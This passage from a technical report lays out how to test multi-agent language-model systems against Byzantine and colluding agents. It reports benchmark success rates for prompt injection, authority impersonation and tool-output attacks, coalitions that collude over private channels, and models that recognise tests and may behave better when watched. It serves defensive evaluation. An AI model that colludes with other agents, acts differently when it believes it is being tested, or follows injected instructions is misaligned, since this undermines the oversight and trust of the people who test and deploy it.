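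Freezing the honest agents tests only one snapshot of them, so it misses attacks that work by teaching them something false over many episodes. If the agents will keep learning in use, the tester has to let them learn in some runs. If the tester picks the best of 63 noisy results, it will tend to be too high, so the lower bound is trustworthy only if the tester measures the chosen attack again on fresh runs.

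### Results to keep apart

A group can be hard to exploit because it does nothing useful. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that agents could all play prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates. Such agents would be difficult to exploit but could still be bad at the game. A tester therefore needs five separate results:

- **Safety:** how often honest agents reach conflicting or unacceptable decisions.
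- **Liveness:** how often they fail to decide before the deadline.
- **Honest agents' outcomes:** their average loss and the largest loss of any one of them.
- **False accusations:** how often the group blames or excludes an honest agent.
- **Performance without attackers:** how well the group does its ordinary work with the defence switched on.

The chance of a false accusation grows with the number of honest agents. If a detector wrongly flags each honest agent in 5 per cent of runs, independently of the others, it will flag at least one of seven honest agents in about 30 per cent of runs. Excluding a wrongly flagged agent also leaves fewer honest members to outvote a real liar.

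Kavathekar and colleagues measure performance without attackers but combine it with safety in one score. Their published figures match a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. Two groups using the CrewAI software had almost the same combined score, 30.0 and 30.9, but one completed 76 per cent of harmless tasks with a safety score of 19, while the other completed 32 per cent with a safety score of 30. Someone choosing between them would need the separate figures.

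Averaging results over attacks is worse, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. The table gives the benchmark's results for GPT-4o agents under a central coordinator called Magentic-One.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Malicious instruction added to the user's request | 78% |
| False claim that the request comes from an authority | 78% |
| Malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output | 8% |
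| One Byzantine agent | 38% |
| Colluding agents | 2% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 8% |
| Average | 35% |

An attacker who knows these figures will succeed 78 per cent of the time. Adding more weak attacks to the benchmark would lower the average success rate without making the group safer.

The 2 per cent success rate for collusion is also weak evidence of resistance. The benchmark classified the other 98 per cent of cases as failed attempts at the harmful task, and none as refusals. Kavathekar and colleagues note that sometimes one colluder did its part and the other did not, so better colluders might do much more harm.

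### How much a small test can show

Suppose a group has no failures in N independent runs. The true failure rate could still be as high as the value U at which N clean runs would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − U)^N = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

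*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alarms from a detector of machine-written text. It adds that the tester must fix the number of runs beforehand. A tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good needs another method.

The usual error bars are unreliable when a test is small or finds no failures. With no failures, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester knew the failure rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that intervals from the bootstrap, a common resampling method, contained the true rate only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the Wilson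 interval, which is designed for proportions.

Testing many coalitions weakens the conclusion further. If each of the 63 coalitions gets 25 clean runs, each bound taken alone is 11 per cent. For all 63 bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the tester can divide the 5 per cent chance of error by 63, which raises each bound to 25 per cent.

All these figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one model are rarely independent. Suppose the 25 runs consist of five scenarios repeated five times each, and a scenario always turns out the same way. The tester then has only five independent observations, and the upper bound is 45 per cent. Rerunning the same attack on the same model mostly measures the randomness in the model's word choice and reveals little about a reworded attack or a different model. The tester learns more from new scenarios, new attack texts and separately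 trained attackers than from repeats.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next session will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bounds stay valid however often the tester looks at the results. But the paper checks them on sessions drawn at random from one fixed collection, whereas an adversary looks for a session in which the group fails.

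### What existing benchmarks and guidance cover

Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) that, to their knowledge, developers tested the security of leading models only one system at a time. As an example of what this can miss, they cited work by Jones and colleagues. Single models asked to produce vulnerable code succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but a capable, cautious model working with a weaker, less restricted one succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

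Hammond and colleagues call for testing, among other things, whether agents can overcome safeguards together, whether cooperation survives malicious members under different network layouts, whether agents can manipulate each other, and whether an attack can spread from one agent to the next. They found very few studies of whether safety schemes that use one AI system to check another can withstand collusion between the two.

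The Concordia contest tests a narrower ability, cooperation with strangers. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on agents from 25 teams, all built on the same small model, Gemma 2. The agents had to haggle, organise strikes and negotiate alliances. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent formed the majority and met a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent joined a majority that behaved differently. The average score was 0.43 out of 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline.

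Resident scenarios with uncooperative outsiders come close to a damage test. But the organisers wrote the outsiders' strategies in advance, and no one trained a coalition to exploit the residents. Testers can learn most from the contest's use of 14 scenarios that contestants had not seen. Several contestants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to those. Developers can fit a defence to familiar attacks in the same way, so testers should keep some attacks secret until the final test.

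*TAMAS* covers more kinds of attack, but its malicious agents follow instructions and do not learn. Its "Byzantine" agent mainly produces nonsense or contradictions, which Kavathekar and colleagues acknowledge are easier to detect than persuasion. Each attack has only 50 cases, so an attack that succeeds once has a measured success rate of 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate is about 9 per cent.

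*Colosseum* comes closest to measuring deviation gain. After each run, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. They then subtract the coalition's average shortfall from the outsiders' average and call the difference the coalition advantage. This shows which group did better in that run, whereas deviation gain is the most a coalition could have achieved. Calculating the coalition advantage also requires knowing who belongs to the coalition.

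Nakamura and colleagues measured how the coalition advantage changed when two agents with ordinary instructions got a private channel. It rose in 11 of 19 models. That count alone is unconvincing, since about half the models would show a rise even if the channel had no effect. When they instructed the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19. They also found agents that planned collusion in their messages but did not carry it out, so a tester has to measure actions as well as messages. Most of the experiments used only five random seeds and gave every agent the same model.

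Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or lie dormant until triggered. Chu sorted the papers alone, and the survey excluded most industry reports, so private tests of this kind may exist.

Official guidance offers little help with groups of agents. According to Chu, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist tampering, but neither the Act nor its technical standards address attacks that arise when agents coordinate. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, also does not explain how to manage such failures.

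### Agents that recognise a test

A test is misleading if agents behave better in it than they would in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked two models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests, and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion unasked in only 2.3 per cent of tests, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Searching transcripts for such remarks would therefore have wrongly suggested that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

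*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all of them represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently at some layer. This difference need not affect behaviour, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

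Suppose an agent recognises half of all tests and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. After 25 clean runs, the upper bound on its failure rate in tests is about 11 per cent. In real use there is no test to recognise, so the bound is roughly double, at about 23 per cent. If the agent recognises every test, clean runs give no bound on its failure rate in real use.

In a group, one agent that notices the test can tell the others. Honest agents that know about the test may also become more suspicious than usual, which would make a defence look better than it is. Recognition matters less with agents trained to deviate, since the tester rewards them for attacking whether or not they recognise the test. It matters most in tests of whether ordinary agents start to misbehave on their own.

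Realistic tasks help, but a tester can't assume they are realistic enough. A more direct check is to run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the agents' behaviour. Chu argues that no evaluation before release can catch an agent that behaves correctly whenever someone evaluates it, and therefore recommends continued monitoring after release.

### A test plan for seven robots

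Suppose a language-model agent controls each of the seven robots. Each agent knows its own preferred speed. The agents discuss for up to ten rounds and then each report a number. A Byzantine agreement protocol that tolerates two faulty members gives all honest robots the same list of reports, and each robot computes the median. A registry decides who may join.

The tester writes down three claims before the first run:

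1. With up to two arbitrary robots, all honest robots adopt the same speed, within the range of honest preferences and before the deadline. This fails in less than 2 per cent of runs.
2. Discussion adds at most 0.2 to the damage that two arbitrary robots could do under the median rule alone, and at most 0.2 to the deviation gain of up to three robots.
3. The group accuses an honest robot in less than 2 per cent of runs.

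The baseline for the second claim is the median rule alone, because the tester can calculate its damage and deviation gain exactly for any set of preferences. These exact values can also be used to check the search. Without discussion, it should find a gain of 1 for three robots on the preferences above. The tester should also plant a weakness in one honest agent, such as obedience to a certain phrase, and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses it, a later failure to find attacks is only weak evidence that none exist.

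| Stage | What the tester runs |
|---|---|
| No attackers | Ordinary discussions with the defence switched on |
| Crashes | One or two robots stop before, during or after sending their reports |
| Random errors | One or two robots add random noise to their reports |
| Fixed lies | Reports of 0 and 1,000, conflicting reports, and plausible lies within the honest range |
| Damage | Attackers trained for each of the 28 sets of one or two robots |
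| Lone deviation | A deviator trained for each of the seven robots |
| Coalitions | Deviators trained for each of the 56 pairs and groups of three, with a private channel and payments |
| False identities | One robot applies to the registry under four more names |

For the three stages with training, the tester uses three kinds of search. One is reinforcement learning from scratch, one starts from the honest agents' own model, and one has a separate language model write and revise persuasive messages. With 28 sets of attackers and 63 coalitions, that makes 273 searches. If that is too many to run, the tester can treat interchangeable robots as one case, but only if they share a model, instructions and position in the network. Coalitions of three exceed the agreement protocol's limit, so the tester must let them send conflicting reports as well as false preferences.

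The coalition stage also needs a control in which the same robots get an extra channel that everyone can read. *Colosseum* could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

The tester then takes the worst attack from each stage and runs it on 300 new sets of preferences, using each set once. The stage without attackers also gets 300 runs, for 2,400 in all. If a stage has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.7 per cent. The bounds for all eight stages hold together with 95 per cent confidence. One failure would raise that stage's bound to 2.4 per cent, and the first claim would fail. The tester applies the same limit to false accusations but counts them separately.

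Damage and deviation gain are averages over the 300 runs, and each needs an error margin. If the margin for the added amount extends above 0.2, the group has not met the second claim. If the margin stays below 0.2, the group has met the claim only for the attacks found. The report gives every stage its own row and has no overall score.

Finally, the tester repeats the private-channel runs and the stage without attackers, with ordinary instructions for every robot. Half the runs contain obvious signs of a test and half look like normal work. Afterwards, the tester asks each robot which kind of run it thinks it was in. If the robots behave worse when the signs are missing, the clean runs from the earlier stages can't support a claim about normal use. The tester should also repeat the training stages whenever someone replaces a model, changes the instructions or admits a new robot, because the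 old attacks were fitted to the group as it was before the change.
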